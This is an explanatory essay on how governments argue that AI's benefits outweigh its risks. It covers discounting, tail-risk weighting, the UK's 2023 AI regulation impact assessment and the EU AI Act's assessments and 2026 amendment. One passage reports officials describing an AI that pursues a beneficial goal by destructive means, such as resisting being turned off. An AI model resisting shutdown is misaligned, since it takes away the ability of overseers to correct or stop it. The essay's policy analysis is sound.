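# How governments justify the claim that AI's benefits outweigh its risks

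## What it means to say that AI's benefits outweigh its risks

Governments often state that artificial intelligence (AI) will do more good than harm, and they spend, legislate and negotiate on that assumption. This is a benefit-risk claim, meaning a claim that the expected good from something exceeds the expected harm. Ministers and officials make such claims in interviews, national strategies, summit declarations and impact assessments (official documents that compare the costs and benefits of policy options before a decision). The calculations behind them range from long to nonexistent, and claims in nearly the same words can concern quite different things.

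In June 2026 President Donald Trump told the American news outlet Axios (2026) that with AI "the good far outweighs the bad" and that his government would find the bad and stop it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, had made a similar point two years earlier. Its *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) said that agencies would "realize significant benefits from AI" but "must also manage a range of risks". Trump was judging the technology as a whole, with America's lead over China in mind, while OMB was judging the tools that agencies use in their own work. Either judgment could be right even if the other were wrong, since an agency's software could do more good than harm while AI did great damage elsewhere.

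### Technology, policy, single use

A claim that benefits outweigh risks can be about AI as a technology, a rule or policy, or one use of AI by one organisation. Each kind of claim needs different evidence.

Judging whether the benefits of AI as a technology outweigh its risks would require an account of everything it does to people's lives over decades, including unintended effects. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, made a claim of that breadth in October 2023. In the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, she said there was "no question that AI can and will transform the world for the better", and named healthcare, hunger and climate change. She added that nobody could harness the benefits without also tackling the dangers, so the good outcome depended on work that governments had yet to do.

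Justifying a policy on AI takes much less than justifying AI itself, because officials judge a policy by the difference it makes. Suppose a rule requires AI developers to test their products, costs them £1 million and prevents £5 million of fraud. That is a good rule whether AI turns out to be beneficial or harmful overall, and the more fraud AI makes possible, the better the rule looks. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK Treasury's manual for comparing policy options, gives a similar example from the railways. Staff who appraise the signalling for a new line don't count the benefits of the line itself or have to show that the town needs a railway, because someone above them has already decided that it does. Appraisals of AI rules tend to take the arrival of AI as given in the same way, so a positive total shows ministers that the rule is better than its alternatives, but not whether AI's benefits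 outweigh its risks.

The evidence for a single use, such as a program that reads hospital scans, is narrower still and covers error rates, staff time and harm to patients. Even a thousand favourable findings of this kind would not show that AI's benefits outweigh its risks overall, because some of the gravest harms that people fear arise outside the approved uses. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published warnings in September 2026 about cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A hospital checking its scan reader has neither the reason nor the means to investigate these risks.

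Official texts can shift within a page from judging AI as a whole to judging whether to regulate it. In a memorandum on how agencies should regulate AI, OMB wrote that AI "is expected to have a positive impact across many sectors", and also that holding back from new regulation "may be appropriate in some cases". The first statement makes the second more persuasive but is not evidence for it. Whether to hold back depends on what a given rule would prevent and what burdens it would impose, and a technology with large benefits can still need rules. OMB also wrote that agencies must carefully assess the risks to privacy, safety and security.

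### The baseline and the total

Governments compare benefits and risks against a baseline, which is what officials assume will happen if the government does nothing new. The UK Treasury calls this "business as usual" and warns in its manual that things will still change, because firms, hospitals and households go on pursuing their aims. Results that would have happened anyway count as "deadweight", and only the rest are credited to the policy. Officials have considerable discretion in choosing the baseline. According to the manual, overstating the costs and risks of business as usual makes government action look too attractive, and understating them does the reverse.

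The baseline is harder to define for AI as a technology, since no government is offering a world without AI. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, argued against a moratorium in September 2026, saying the United States would "lose the race to China", which he called a threat to every American. His baseline is a world in which China leads. Compared with that world, fast American development may look better even if AI does more harm than good overall, because both futures contain AI. A reader who takes "the good outweighs the bad" as a claim about AI itself, when the speaker means a claim about which country leads in AI, will misjudge which evidence is relevant.

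After setting the baseline, officials list the effects of each option and monetise as many as they can, which means giving each one a value in money that enters the total. In Britain, officials give some other number for effects they cannot monetise, and describe effects in words when no reliable number exists. The Treasury gives national security as an example of an effect that officials generally cannot monetise. Many of the worst outcomes that people fear from AI are also of this kind, so assessments usually describe them in words and leave them out of the total.

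The monetised effects go into a net present value, which is benefits minus costs over a period, with later years given less weight by a yearly discount rate. If B is the benefit in a given year, C the cost and r the discount rate, then

NPV = (B₀ − C₀) + (B₁ − C₁)/(1 + r) + (B₂ − C₂)/(1 + r)² + …

and so on to the last year. The British rate is 3.5% for the first thirty years, after removing inflation, so that £1,000 of benefit five years away counts as £842. One percentage point of that rate is an allowance for catastrophe, according to the UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, which means that catastrophe enters ordinary British appraisals as a reason to care less about later years.

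If a programme spends £100 million this year teaching hospitals to use AI, and the hospitals save £60 million of staff time in each of the next two years, the savings are worth £58 million and £56 million today at a discount rate of 3.5% a year. The programme's net present value is therefore £14 million. But if a quarter of the savings would have come from hospitals that were going to adopt the tools anyway, only £45 million a year is due to the programme. Those savings are worth about £85.5 million today, which leaves a loss of £14.5 million. The tools are the same in both cases, and the result changes from a gain to a loss only because of the assumption about what would have happened without the programme.

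### How an unlikely loss can reverse the result

Officials rarely know a benefit or a cost for certain, so they can estimate its expected value by multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding up the results. They can also use the single most likely value. The Treasury manual allows either as a central estimate. The two are close for most purposes, but they diverge when there is a small chance of a very bad outcome.

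Suppose a policy to speed up AI development brings £10 billion more in benefits than in ordinary costs, and also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident costing £20 trillion. The most likely result is a gain of £10 billion. The expected loss from the accident is a thousandth of £20 trillion, or £20 billion, so the policy's expected value is minus £10 billion. Two analysts who agree on all these figures could therefore disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risks, if one uses the most likely result and the other uses the expected value.

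Ranges around the central estimate do little to account for rare disasters. A common one is the P90 cost, the level that only one in ten comparable projects exceeds. If an accident has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the P90 cost is the same whether the accident would cost £20 million or £20 trillion. The Treasury acknowledges in its manual that confidence intervals and P90 values often fail to capture tail risks, which it describes as rare outcomes with "extreme and disproportionate costs", such as a pandemic.

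Whether the policy in the example shows a net gain or a net loss depends on the probability of the accident, which no one can measure well. The Treasury calls estimating probabilities "often challenging and subjective" even for ordinary projects. If the chance is one in ten thousand instead of one in a thousand, the expected loss falls to £2 billion and the policy comes out £8 billion ahead. The break-even probability is one in two thousand. Leaving the accident out of the calculation does not avoid the guess, because it gives the same total as setting the probability to zero. Small chances of large gains, such as faster AI yielding a cure for a major disease, belong in the calculation on the same terms as a small chance of ruin.

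Decision makers also don't have to act on an expected value. The Treasury tells them to consider their appetite for risk, and a cautious government might turn down a risky policy even if its average result is good.

### Counted, given reduced weight, or left out

A tail risk is an outcome that people think unlikely but that would do so much harm that it could decide the whole comparison. An official document can count such a risk, give it reduced weight or leave it out. To judge which of these has happened, readers can ask whether the risk, as the officials treated it, could have changed their conclusion. They can check this by assuming the harm is much more likely or much larger, reapplying the officials' own method and seeing whether the recommendation changes. The number of pages on the subject is a poor guide to how the officials treated the risk.

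In the example above, officials count the accident if they include the full £20 trillion loss in the sum. This holds even if they settle on odds of one in ten thousand and approve the policy, since worse odds would have led them to reject it. They give the risk reduced weight if they include only a quarter of the loss, perhaps because the rest falls abroad or after the ten years that British appraisals of regulations normally cover. At odds of one in a thousand, the accident then takes £5 billion off the total, and the policy passes with £5 billion to spare. Only odds worse than one in five hundred would stop it, compared with one in two thousand if they included the full loss. Officials leave the accident out if they discuss it under "wider risks" but recommend the policy based only on the £10 billion, because no change in the odds could have altered their recommendation.

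The test does not require officials to put a monetary value on every benefit and harm. British officials may recommend an option whose monetised costs exceed its monetised benefits if the unmonetised benefits are large enough. By the same logic, they may reject an option whose monetised benefits exceed its monetised costs if it could cause a serious enough unmonetised harm. Officials can take such a harm into account by stating how likely it would have to be for them to choose differently. The test judges only the published argument, so it cannot take into account a danger that a minister worried about privately but the published assessment barely mentions.

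A spoken claim has no method to rerun, but one can still ask what would have changed the speaker's mind. In September 2026, after Amodei called for slower AI development, Trump insisted that AI would bring "more good than bad", as Hagstrom (2026) reported in *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*. According to NPR, Trump also told reporters that the direst warnings were exaggerated and that "negative forces" were making claims about things that won't happen. Saying that these things won't happen sets their probability to zero, which excludes the tail risk from the comparison, however large the loss would be, and Trump gave no number to support this. When he promised in June to find the bad and stop it, he acknowledged the harm but left it out of the balance by assuming that prevention would succeed. How far it will succeed is a large part of what he and Amodei disagree about.

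### Who gains and who bears the risk

A positive total means that the gains exceed the losses, but the gains and losses may go to different people. To account for differences in income, the Treasury manual's method multiplies each group's gain or loss by a welfare weight, which is the ratio of the national median income to the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3. A group on half the median gets a weight of about 2.46, and a group on twice the median about 0.41. If a policy to automate office work brought £100 million to households on twice the median income and cost households on half the median £50 million, the unweighted total would be a gain of £50 million. With the weights, the gain would shrink to about £41 million and the loss would grow to about £123 million, for a net loss of about £82 million. Officials who use the weights must show both the weighted and unweighted results.

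Apart from its effects on income, AI separates the people who take a risk from the people exposed to it. A developer's shareholders profit from a powerful model, while an attack carried out with the model's help can harm anyone. Liability can make the developer bear some of those losses. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, told AI executives that they "face massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. But a company can't pay more than it is worth, so victims bear any losses beyond that.

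Whether benefits outweigh risks also depends on whose benefits and risks are counted. A British appraisal covers residents of the United Kingdom, with few exceptions, and leaves out people who might live there in future. Because fewer than one in a hundred of the world's people live in Britain, the appraisal would count less than a hundredth of the harm from a disaster that struck everyone alike, even if officials handled its probability correctly. This restriction is sensible for a road or a hospital, but the worst AI accidents could cross every border, so each government could find the risk to its own residents acceptable when the world as a whole should not accept it.

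### Which documents must contain a calculation

Only some official documents have to calculate costs and benefits. In Britain, the Treasury's method for doing so is mandatory for proposals that involve significant public spending, which need a business case. It also governs regulatory impact assessments, which departments should publish when they lay the legislation before Parliament. Even then, departments have to put a monetary value on effects only where possible, so an assessment can follow the rules while describing its largest risk only in words.

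Rules for single uses of AI can set a threshold that an agency can meet without adding up benefits and risks. For example, in the memorandum that replaced its 2024 guidance, OMB requires minimum safeguards for AI that could significantly affect people, and tells agencies to stop using a tool if they cannot properly reduce its risks.

National strategies, ministers' speeches, summit declarations and the reports of international bodies face no comparable requirement. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, lists ten priority benefits of AI and ten priority risks in *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*. The benefits include faster science and higher productivity, and the risks include cyberattacks and the concentration of power. Showing that the benefits outweigh the risks also requires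 estimating how likely and how large each one is.

The broadest claims, about AI as a technology, thus appear mostly where no rule requires a calculation. When these claims include a figure, it is often a forecast of economic growth. The UK government tells its appraisers to disregard growth when they compare options, reasoning that few proposals are large enough to affect the whole economy. Such forecasts may help to explain why a government wants an AI policy, but under the Treasury's rules they cannot be used to show that one AI policy is better than another.

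## Britain's 2023 impact assessment of AI regulation

In March 2023 the British government proposed a way of regulating AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out its calculation of the cost in the *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023). Officials took the spread of AI as given and compared ways of regulating it. Every option they costed had a negative total, but they still recommended one because of benefits they had described mostly in words.

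The British government wrote the assessment for a public consultation. It said that some of the assumptions lacked sufficient evidence and that it had published the figures partly to show how it proposed to calculate them. It promised a final version with better evidence.

### The baseline and three options

In the baseline, Parliament passes no AI law and British regulators continue to use their existing powers. Those powers come from at least 18 legal frameworks, such as equality, data protection and product safety law, which affect AI only indirectly. The European Union (EU) passes its AI Act as the European Commission drafted it in April 2021. British firms that sell AI in the EU comply with the Act for those sales, and other British firms don't adopt it voluntarily because of the cost.

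The lightest option DSIT compared with this baseline was a set of voluntary principles, such as fairness and transparency, which existing regulators would apply as far as their powers allowed. The preferred option added a statutory duty on those regulators to have regard to the principles, and a central team of about 50 people to monitor risks and look for gaps in the rules. Neither option put new legal obligations on firms.

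The strictest option was a central AI regulator with about 300 staff and requirements modelled on the EU's draft Act. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and require record-keeping, accuracy testing and human oversight for high-risk systems. Fines could reach 6% of a company's global revenue.

The totals cover ten years, in 2019 prices, at the standard British discount rate. Small differences in the sums are due to rounding.

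| £ million over ten years | Voluntary principles | Statutory duty (preferred) | Central regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance by businesses | 107.4 | 201.9 | 6,664.0 |
| Time spent reading the rules | 2.7 | 5.2 | 33.7 |
| Profit lost on banned AI systems | 48.4 | 48.4 | 483.7 |
| Costs to government | 45.0 | 131.6 | 385.3 |
| Benefit: extra profit from greater demand for AI | 35.9 | 35.9 | 56.7 |
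| **Net present value** | **−167.6** | **−351.1** | **−7,510.1** |

On these figures alone the government should have done nothing. The case for the statutory duty depends on what the table leaves out.

### Where the £7.5 billion comes from

Compliance makes up 88% of the cost of the central regulator option. DSIT took the cost per AI system from the study behind the EU's impact assessment and converted it into pounds, using British wages. Compliance would cost £36,981 for a high-risk system and £3,305 for a lower-risk system that deals directly with people. For the two lighter options, officials used 10% of each figure, reasoning that closer attention from regulators would prompt some extra work even without a new law.

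The impact assessment assumed that about 3,400 businesses made AI in 2023 and 573,000 used it. It estimated that 80% of the makers and 10% of the users would take action under the statutory duty. Under the central regulator, all of the makers would, along with 40% of the users, roughly the share that build AI in-house. It also assumed that users would pay half as much per system as makers.

DSIT estimated compliance costs for 2023 at £16.7 million under the statutory duty and £561.6 million under the central regulator. Users would pay £512.8 million of the larger sum, forty times the £12.8 million they would pay under the statutory duty. That entire difference comes from two assumptions about the central regulator, that each system would cost ten times as much to bring into line and that four times as many users would act. DSIT rated its confidence in each of its assumptions green, amber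 or red. It rated both of these red, with the comment "No evidence to support this estimate".

Better evidence would probably not have closed the gap between the two options, because mandatory testing costs more than voluntary changes. If firms under the statutory duty had faced half of the EU's costs per system instead of a tenth, that option's total would have fallen to about −£1.16 billion, still far above the central regulator's −£7.5 billion. Officials did not publish a test of the one-tenth assumption, but they did vary the number of firms affected, the number of systems per firm and the share of systems that count as high-risk. Raising the high-risk share from 8% to 33%, a figure from a survey of start-ups, lowered the central regulator's total to −£21.9 billion and the statutory duty's to −£786 million.

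DSIT treated the wide range of possible costs as a further reason to reject the central regulator. None of its tests varied the amount of harm that regulation would prevent, although uncertainty about that harm could have counted in favour of strict rules.

Officials did not estimate the cost of applying the central regulator's rules only to the makers of AI. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), which the government commissioned, recommended targeting the rules to avoid high costs for non-AI firms that build their own tools. Covering only the makers of AI would have cut the cost of compliance in 2023 from £561.6 million to £48.8 million. Assuming the same proportion over ten years, the option's total would have been about −£1.4 billion. It would also have protected people less, since a bank or an employer that built its own AI would have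 escaped the rules. But it would have cost only about £1 billion more than the statutory duty, rather than £7 billion more, and ministers could have weighed the extra protection against that smaller sum.

### The value of a little more trust

The only benefit in the totals is extra profit for AI firms. DSIT reasoned that better regulation would make people trust AI more and therefore buy more of it. For 2023, under either of the lighter options, the main calculation was

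0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11,232m × 10% = £2.7m

The first number is the expected rise in public trust, on a scale from one to five. Officials multiplied it by 40% because they judged two of the five sources of perceived risk they found in the literature to be relevant to AI regulation. That gives an improvement of 0.02 points in how risky people think AI is.

The 0.12 comes from a statistical study of online shopping and links perceived risk to people's intention to buy. Multiplying it by 0.02 gives 0.0024, which officials treated as a 0.24% rise in the AI sector's revenue of £11,232 million, or about £27 million. At a 10% profit margin, that is £2.7 million in profit. A second calculation adds £0.1 million on the assumption that more trusting customers share more data, which makes AI firms more productive. Including the sector's growth, the two gains total £35.9 million over ten years.

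DSIT gave green ratings only to the revenue and the profit margin. It rated the 0.05 red because the figure rested on expert judgement rather than measurement. Officials had asked experts how each part of the regulation would affect trust and how much of the market it would reach. The 0.12 was also rated red, and DSIT called it a "weak assumption" because the study was about e-commerce, not AI. Officials also assumed that trust stood at four out of five, although elsewhere in the assessment they cited a survey in which only 32% of the British public trusted businesses' use of AI. The formula above does not use that starting level, but the assumption suggests how little officials knew about the trust they were trying to change.

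The calculation multiplies its inputs together, so an error in any of them changes the result by the same percentage. If the experts had estimated a 0.1-point rise in trust, the benefit would have doubled. They estimated that a central regulator would raise trust by 0.08 points, which is why its benefit is £56.7 million instead of £35.9 million. The formula also assumes that sales change by the same percentage as people's intentions to buy, and it does not subtract the profits other firms lose when customers spend more on AI.

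None of this affected the recommendation. The benefit of the statutory duty ranged from £4.2 million with the most pessimistic numbers DSIT tried to £121.6 million with the most optimistic, and even the higher figure left a loss of £265.4 million. The bigger limitation is that the formula has no term for harm, so a rule that reassured people without making AI any safer would score as well as one that prevented injuries.

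### Benefits that stayed outside the total

DSIT did put a number on one kind of harm, using an example from Frontier Economics. A 2018 study had estimated that workplace discrimination costs the British economy £127 billion. If AI were responsible for 1% of that, and regulation made a discriminatory outcome 10% less likely, the benefit would be

£127bn × 1% × 10% = £127m

which officials rounded to roughly £100 million. They could not say what period the figure covered, because the original study was no longer online. That matters a great deal. A single benefit of £100 million would be nearly three times the trust benefit, but would still leave the statutory duty about £250 million short. A benefit of £100 million every year would be worth nearly £800 million over the ten years and would turn the loss into a gain of more than £400 million.

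Officials kept the example out of the totals, explaining that AI harms vary with context and that many have no accepted monetary value. This was reasonable, since the 1% and the 10% were only illustrations. But while they excluded unsupported figures for the harm regulation would prevent, they included them for its cost to business and its effect on sales. For instance, they had no evidence for the 10% by which they scaled down the EU's compliance costs.

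The consultancy Frontier Economics reported that it was not yet possible to quantify the benefits of preventing harm, and called its finding about trust "indicative". It warned that readers would find it "tempting to only look at the quantitative analysis", even though a key benefit of regulating AI appeared only in the qualitative part.

The totals also left out a larger commercial benefit. Government research had forecast that British businesses would spend £119 billion on AI in 2025 in a central scenario and £139 billion in an optimistic one, and had identified regulation as one of six main barriers to adoption. DSIT supposed that better regulation might deliver 10% to 20% of the £20 billion difference, or £2 billion to £4 billion a year. This extra spending is not a net benefit, because the buyers give up the money. But at the 10% profit margin used in the trust calculation, it would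 mean profits of £200 million to £400 million a year, roughly a hundred times the £2.7 million in the formula. The larger estimate relies on clearer rules and the smaller one on greater trust, but the monetised total still depended heavily on which of them officials chose to include.

### Human extinction as an externality

DSIT's reasons for regulating AI included its negative externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction. Officials wrote that present-day systems can cause such harms by manipulating opinion or widening inequality. Other harms, they wrote, would come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all or most intellectual tasks that people can do. Developing AGI could have "existential impacts", which they defined as human extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

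Officials described two ways AI could cause devastation. Someone might program it to do so, or people might give it a beneficial goal that it pursues by destructive means, for example by resisting being turned off. Officials noted that forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive vary widely, and that it could also bring large benefits to future generations. They concluded that it was "prudent and sensible" to build up the capacity to regulate these risks.

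DSIT attached no probability or cost to any of this. In the table of benefits, it rated "Reduced AI risks and harms" as "Low" for the voluntary principles, "Medium" for the statutory duty and "High" for the central regulator. The explanation of those ratings covers discrimination, online shopping and how firmly each option would bind regulators and firms, but not AGI. By comparison, DSIT put the cost of reading a 60-page document at £109 per small firm, assuming one employee would take three hours at £36.45 an hour.

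The officials' method would have produced the same recommendation even if they had believed catastrophe was ten times as likely. The central regulator already had the highest rating, and they had no rule for weighing a "High" against £7 billion. DSIT cited catastrophe as a reason to act but did not use it to choose among the options. Leaving it out of the totals is equivalent to assuming that the chance of catastrophe is the same under every option, including doing nothing.

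That assumption may have been close to right. The EU's draft rules covered areas such as exam scoring, traffic management and police use of facial recognition, and officials had not designed any of the options around AGI. A British regulator would also have had little power over a foreign laboratory that had not yet released its system in Britain. All three options may therefore have done too little about AGI, and the assessment may have needed a fourth.

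DSIT planned to deal with unforeseen dangers through a central team that would scan for new risks and find gaps in the law. The government would then propose targeted legislation. Officials argued that this would adapt better than fixed rules, and noted that ChatGPT had not been released when the EU proposed its Act. They acknowledged that legislation would lag behind new risks, but judged the delay "on balance acceptable". That is reasonable for a biased hiring tool, because the harm is limited and courts can compensate the victims. No government could correct its mistake after extinction, so it would have to act before the harm appeared, and officials did not say how their approach would do that.

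### What the choice says about unpriced benefits

By recommending an option with a negative total, officials revealed something about how much they thought its unmonetised benefits were worth. Let U be the value in millions of pounds of everything that an option does and that officials left without a price, with unpriced costs subtracted from unpriced benefits. If DSIT chose the option that it thought best overall, then

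- U(statutory duty) is at least 351.1, because officials preferred it to doing nothing
- U(statutory duty) − U(voluntary principles) is at least 183.5, because they thought the duty and the central team worth the extra cost
- U(central regulator) − U(statutory duty) is at most 7,159.0, because they rejected the strictest option

Nowhere did they state a figure for U, or say that it fell within these limits.

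The minimum of £351.1 million is modest, at about £45 million a year, or roughly £5 per British resident over the decade. Preventing a small amount of discrimination or fraud could meet it, so the recommendation to act is easy to defend even without mentioning AGI.

Rejecting the central regulator is harder to assess. It would have cost an extra £7,159 million over the decade, or about £107 per resident. If the £127 billion cost of discrimination is an annual figure and AI causes 1% of it, a regulator that cut AI's share by 50% instead of 10% would save about £4 billion more over ten years. That is more than half the extra cost, from reducing one kind of harm in one setting. These percentages are no better founded than those in the original example, but they show that benefits large enough to cover the extra cost were not obviously unattainable. The labels "Medium" and "High" are not enough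 to determine whether the step from one to the other was worth that cost.

The limit of £7,159 million also depends on the compliance costs. It falls to about £4.1 billion with the smallest number of affected firms that DSIT tested, and rises to about £21.1 billion if 33% of systems are classed as high-risk. Officials would have reached the same verdict across a fivefold range in the value of the forgone benefits.

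Officials may not have thought those benefits were small. The central regulator also had unpriced costs, including higher prices, barriers to trade with countries outside the EU and the loss of harmless products caught by its bans. If those costs came to £3 billion, officials could have valued the extra protection at up to £10 billion and still rejected the regulator. They also compared the options against the policy objectives of economic growth, public trust and Britain's position as a global leader in AI. A minister who cared mostly about growth and leadership could have rejected the central regulator without forming a view of how much harm it would prevent.

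The £7,159 million can also be a starting point for calculating a break-even probability, which here means how much the stricter rules would have had to reduce the chance of a catastrophe to be justified. DSIT did not calculate one.

### Review and aftermath

Departments normally send their impact assessments to the Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that comments on the quality of the evidence, not the merits of the policy. The 2023 assessment has a committee reference number on its cover, but the space for the committee's opinion is blank, so the published document contains no independent review of the figures. The update notes to *RPC opinions*, a collection of the committee's reviews under the current rules, do not list a review of a general AI law, though many notes name only a department.

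DSIT had said it would publish a final-stage assessment with firmer estimates of compliance costs and the effect on trust, but it appears not to have done so. The government had planned from the start to launch the principles as voluntary and add the statutory duty later if it proved necessary in practice. It therefore launched a mixture of the two lighter options, for which there was no separate estimate of net present value.

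In February 2024 the government replied to the consultation in DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which has an annex summarising the evidence on impacts. PoliticsHome reported that ministers were keeping to existing regulators and law but accepted that binding measures would be necessary at some point. They set aside £10 million to improve regulators' capabilities. The 2023 assessment had estimated that the statutory duty would cost £12.2 million to run in its first year.

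*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a later move from adapting existing frameworks to a commitment to new legislation. The law firm Pinsent Masons, however, says that Britain has no overarching framework for the use of AI and that regulators apply five general principles within their own sectors. Ministers have continued to work through those regulators. *AI-driven innovation* (Kendall and Kyle, 2026), a January letter to the head of the Civil Aviation Authority, asked for regulation that actively supports investment and innovation, and called AI an immediate opportunity.

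In the preferred option, one of the central team's main jobs was to find gaps in the rules. This was part of the reason officials thought they could safely do without stricter law. Three years later, the Royal Statistical Society (2026) wrote to the minister for AI asking that someone be given clear responsibility for finding such gaps.

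## The European Union's assessments of the AI Act and its 2026 amendment

In its *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the draft AI Act, the European Commission estimated what the Act would cost AI suppliers, but described its benefits for people's safety and rights only in words. In 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's main duties and used its 2021 cost figures to calculate the savings. It gave no figure for the protection people would lose during the delay.

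### Costs in euros, protection in words

Commission officials compared five options. The lightest was a voluntary label for trustworthy AI, and the second was separate laws for particular problems as they arose. The third would regulate only "high-risk" AI, meaning safety components of products and systems that can seriously affect people's rights, such as recruitment software. Before selling such a system, suppliers would have to show that they had met requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The fourth, which the Commission preferred, added voluntary codes of conduct for all other AI. The strictest would apply the same requirements to every AI system.

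The costs below are the Commission's maximum estimates for 2025. The last column gives its judgement of how well each option would keep AI safe and protect rights, compared with doing nothing.

| Option | Compliance | Verification | Safety and rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary label | €0–3bn | €0 | No more effective |
| Separate laws | No estimate | No estimate | Partially more effective |
| Duties for high-risk AI | €100–500m | About €100m | More effective |
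| The same, plus voluntary codes (preferred) | €100–500m, and up to €3bn if all other suppliers join | Slightly over €100m | More effective |
| Duties for all AI | About €3bn | €1–3bn | Much more effective |

These estimates assume an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. Its supplier would spend up to €2,763 on data requirements, €4,390 on documentation and €3,627 on information for users, or about €10,800 in all. Officials assumed that suppliers would do about a third of this work anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000 per system. They described this as 4–5% of the development cost, although it is closer to 4%. Applying that percentage to a high forecast of €65 billion in AI investment gave a cost of about €3 billion for all AI. If 5% to 15% of systems were high-risk, their share would be €100 million to €500 million. A review by an outside body would add €3,000 to €7,500 for each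 system that needed one.

The figures came from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which British officials also used in 2023. According to the legal information service DataGuidance, the study estimated compliance costs at 17% of AI investment, about four times the Commission's percentage. The Commission's percentage appears to be lower because it excludes two items on the Commission's own list of costs, €10,733 for accuracy and robustness and €7,764 for human oversight. With these included, the five items total €29,277, which is 17% of €170,000. Officials left out accuracy and robustness because suppliers must make sure their products work anyway, and human oversight because users pay for it. Both choices are reasonable for a well-run supplier, but a careless supplier and its customer could together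 face more than four times the headline cost.

### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board

The Commission's internal board for checking the quality of impact assessments rejected the first draft of the AI Act's assessment in December 2020. Its objections appear in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021). The Board asked why officials had chosen four practices to ban, how they had drawn up the list of high-risk systems, and how anyone could reliably identify high risks in systems that keep changing. It found the policy options incomplete and their content unclear. It also asked how the Act would fit with planned rules on liability, and whether its fixed costs would keep small companies out of the market.

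Officials resubmitted the assessment in February 2021, and the Board approved it after noting "significant improvements". The published version has a table of alternatives that officials considered and rejected, such as banning predictive policing. The Board still complained that officials had not justified or sourced their cost figures, and it asked where and why the figures differed from those in the supporting study.

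The Board did not object in either opinion that the benefits had not been quantified. It attached the Commission's draft table of benefits, in which the entry for "Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" is "Not quantifiable". A note defines this as impossible to calculate and gives the value of avoiding infringements of rights as an example.

That claim is too strong for a category that includes deaths and injuries. Transport departments routinely use a value of preventing a fatality, which is the sum they will spend on small reductions in risk that together would save one life on average. Two years later, British officials produced a rough figure for workplace discrimination. A wrongful arrest is harder to price, but the Commission could still have estimated how many people the Act would protect from one. It did cite a figure for growth, from a study by the European Parliament's researchers.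 The study suggested that common EU rules on AI ethics, instead of separate national ones, could add €294.9 billion to the economy by 2030.

### Rights that outweigh profit

Commission officials also gave a principled reason for leaving rights out of the cost-benefit calculation. They described hypothetical recruitment software that is profitable only if its supplier does not have to prevent it from discriminating against women. The Act would force this product off the market, and officials wrote that in such cases the right to equal treatment "prevails over the loss of economic activity". If that is right, a larger loss of profit does not strengthen the case for allowing discrimination, and there is no need to estimate the cost of the discrimination.

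Yet officials did weigh rights against money when they rejected the strictest option. They conceded that imposing duties on all AI might protect every fundamental right better, but called it disproportionate because it would cost far more for little or no extra benefit. They also warned that the burden could stop suppliers from developing useful low-risk systems, including some that detect bias. In their paragraph on cost-effectiveness, they weighed the extra cost against only one benefit, greater trust in AI, which was also the main benefit that British officials put a monetary value on in 2023.

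The preferred option would cost suppliers €200 million to €600 million a year, excluding the voluntary codes. That is at most about €1.30 per EU resident, and preventing a modest amount of injury or discrimination would justify it. The strictest option would cost €4 billion to €6 billion, or roughly €9 to €13 per resident. The extra protection might not have been worth that much, since most of the additional systems posed little risk, but officials did not demonstrate this.

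### How duties for general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission did not consider catastrophe when it compared the options, so a greater danger of one could not have changed its recommendation. The worst harms it considered were death, injury and material damage, and one of the most serious examples was software that manages critical utilities. It also did not estimate the costs or benefits of regulating general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks.

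Their approach was a poor fit for general models. Suppliers would have each high-risk system certified for a specific purpose, and anyone who substantially changed that purpose would take on the supplier's duties. A company that turned a general model into a recruitment tool would therefore be responsible for the tool, while the model's developer might have no duties.

National governments and the European Parliament changed the AI Act's treatment of general-purpose AI during the negotiations. In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT came out, the Council of the EU, which represents the governments, agreed that some of the requirements for high-risk systems could extend to general-purpose AI, but only after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. In June 2023, Parliament proposed requiring developers of these models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. That autumn, France, Germany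 and Italy argued for self-regulation instead of binding rules.

The compromise of December 2023 required all developers of general-purpose models to provide some documentation, and placed further duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The risks named in the Act's preamble include help with making chemical or biological weapons and problems keeping models under human control.

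Lawmakers thus acknowledged catastrophe as a reason for regulation, but neither Parliament nor the Council appears to have published an impact assessment of the new duties. An agreement between the EU institutions allows both to assess their own substantial amendments but does not require it. The duties may still be justified, but without an assessment, nobody stated how much risk they should remove, and a later code of practice left developers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

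### The Digital Omnibus and its savings

Most of the duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026. By late 2025 the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were behind schedule, and some governments had not named the authorities that would enforce the rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the amendments took effect on 27 July. Suppliers of stand-alone systems such as recruitment software now have until December 2027 to comply, and suppliers of AI in regulated products have until August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force.

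The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that the AI measures in the Commission's proposal would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million a year.

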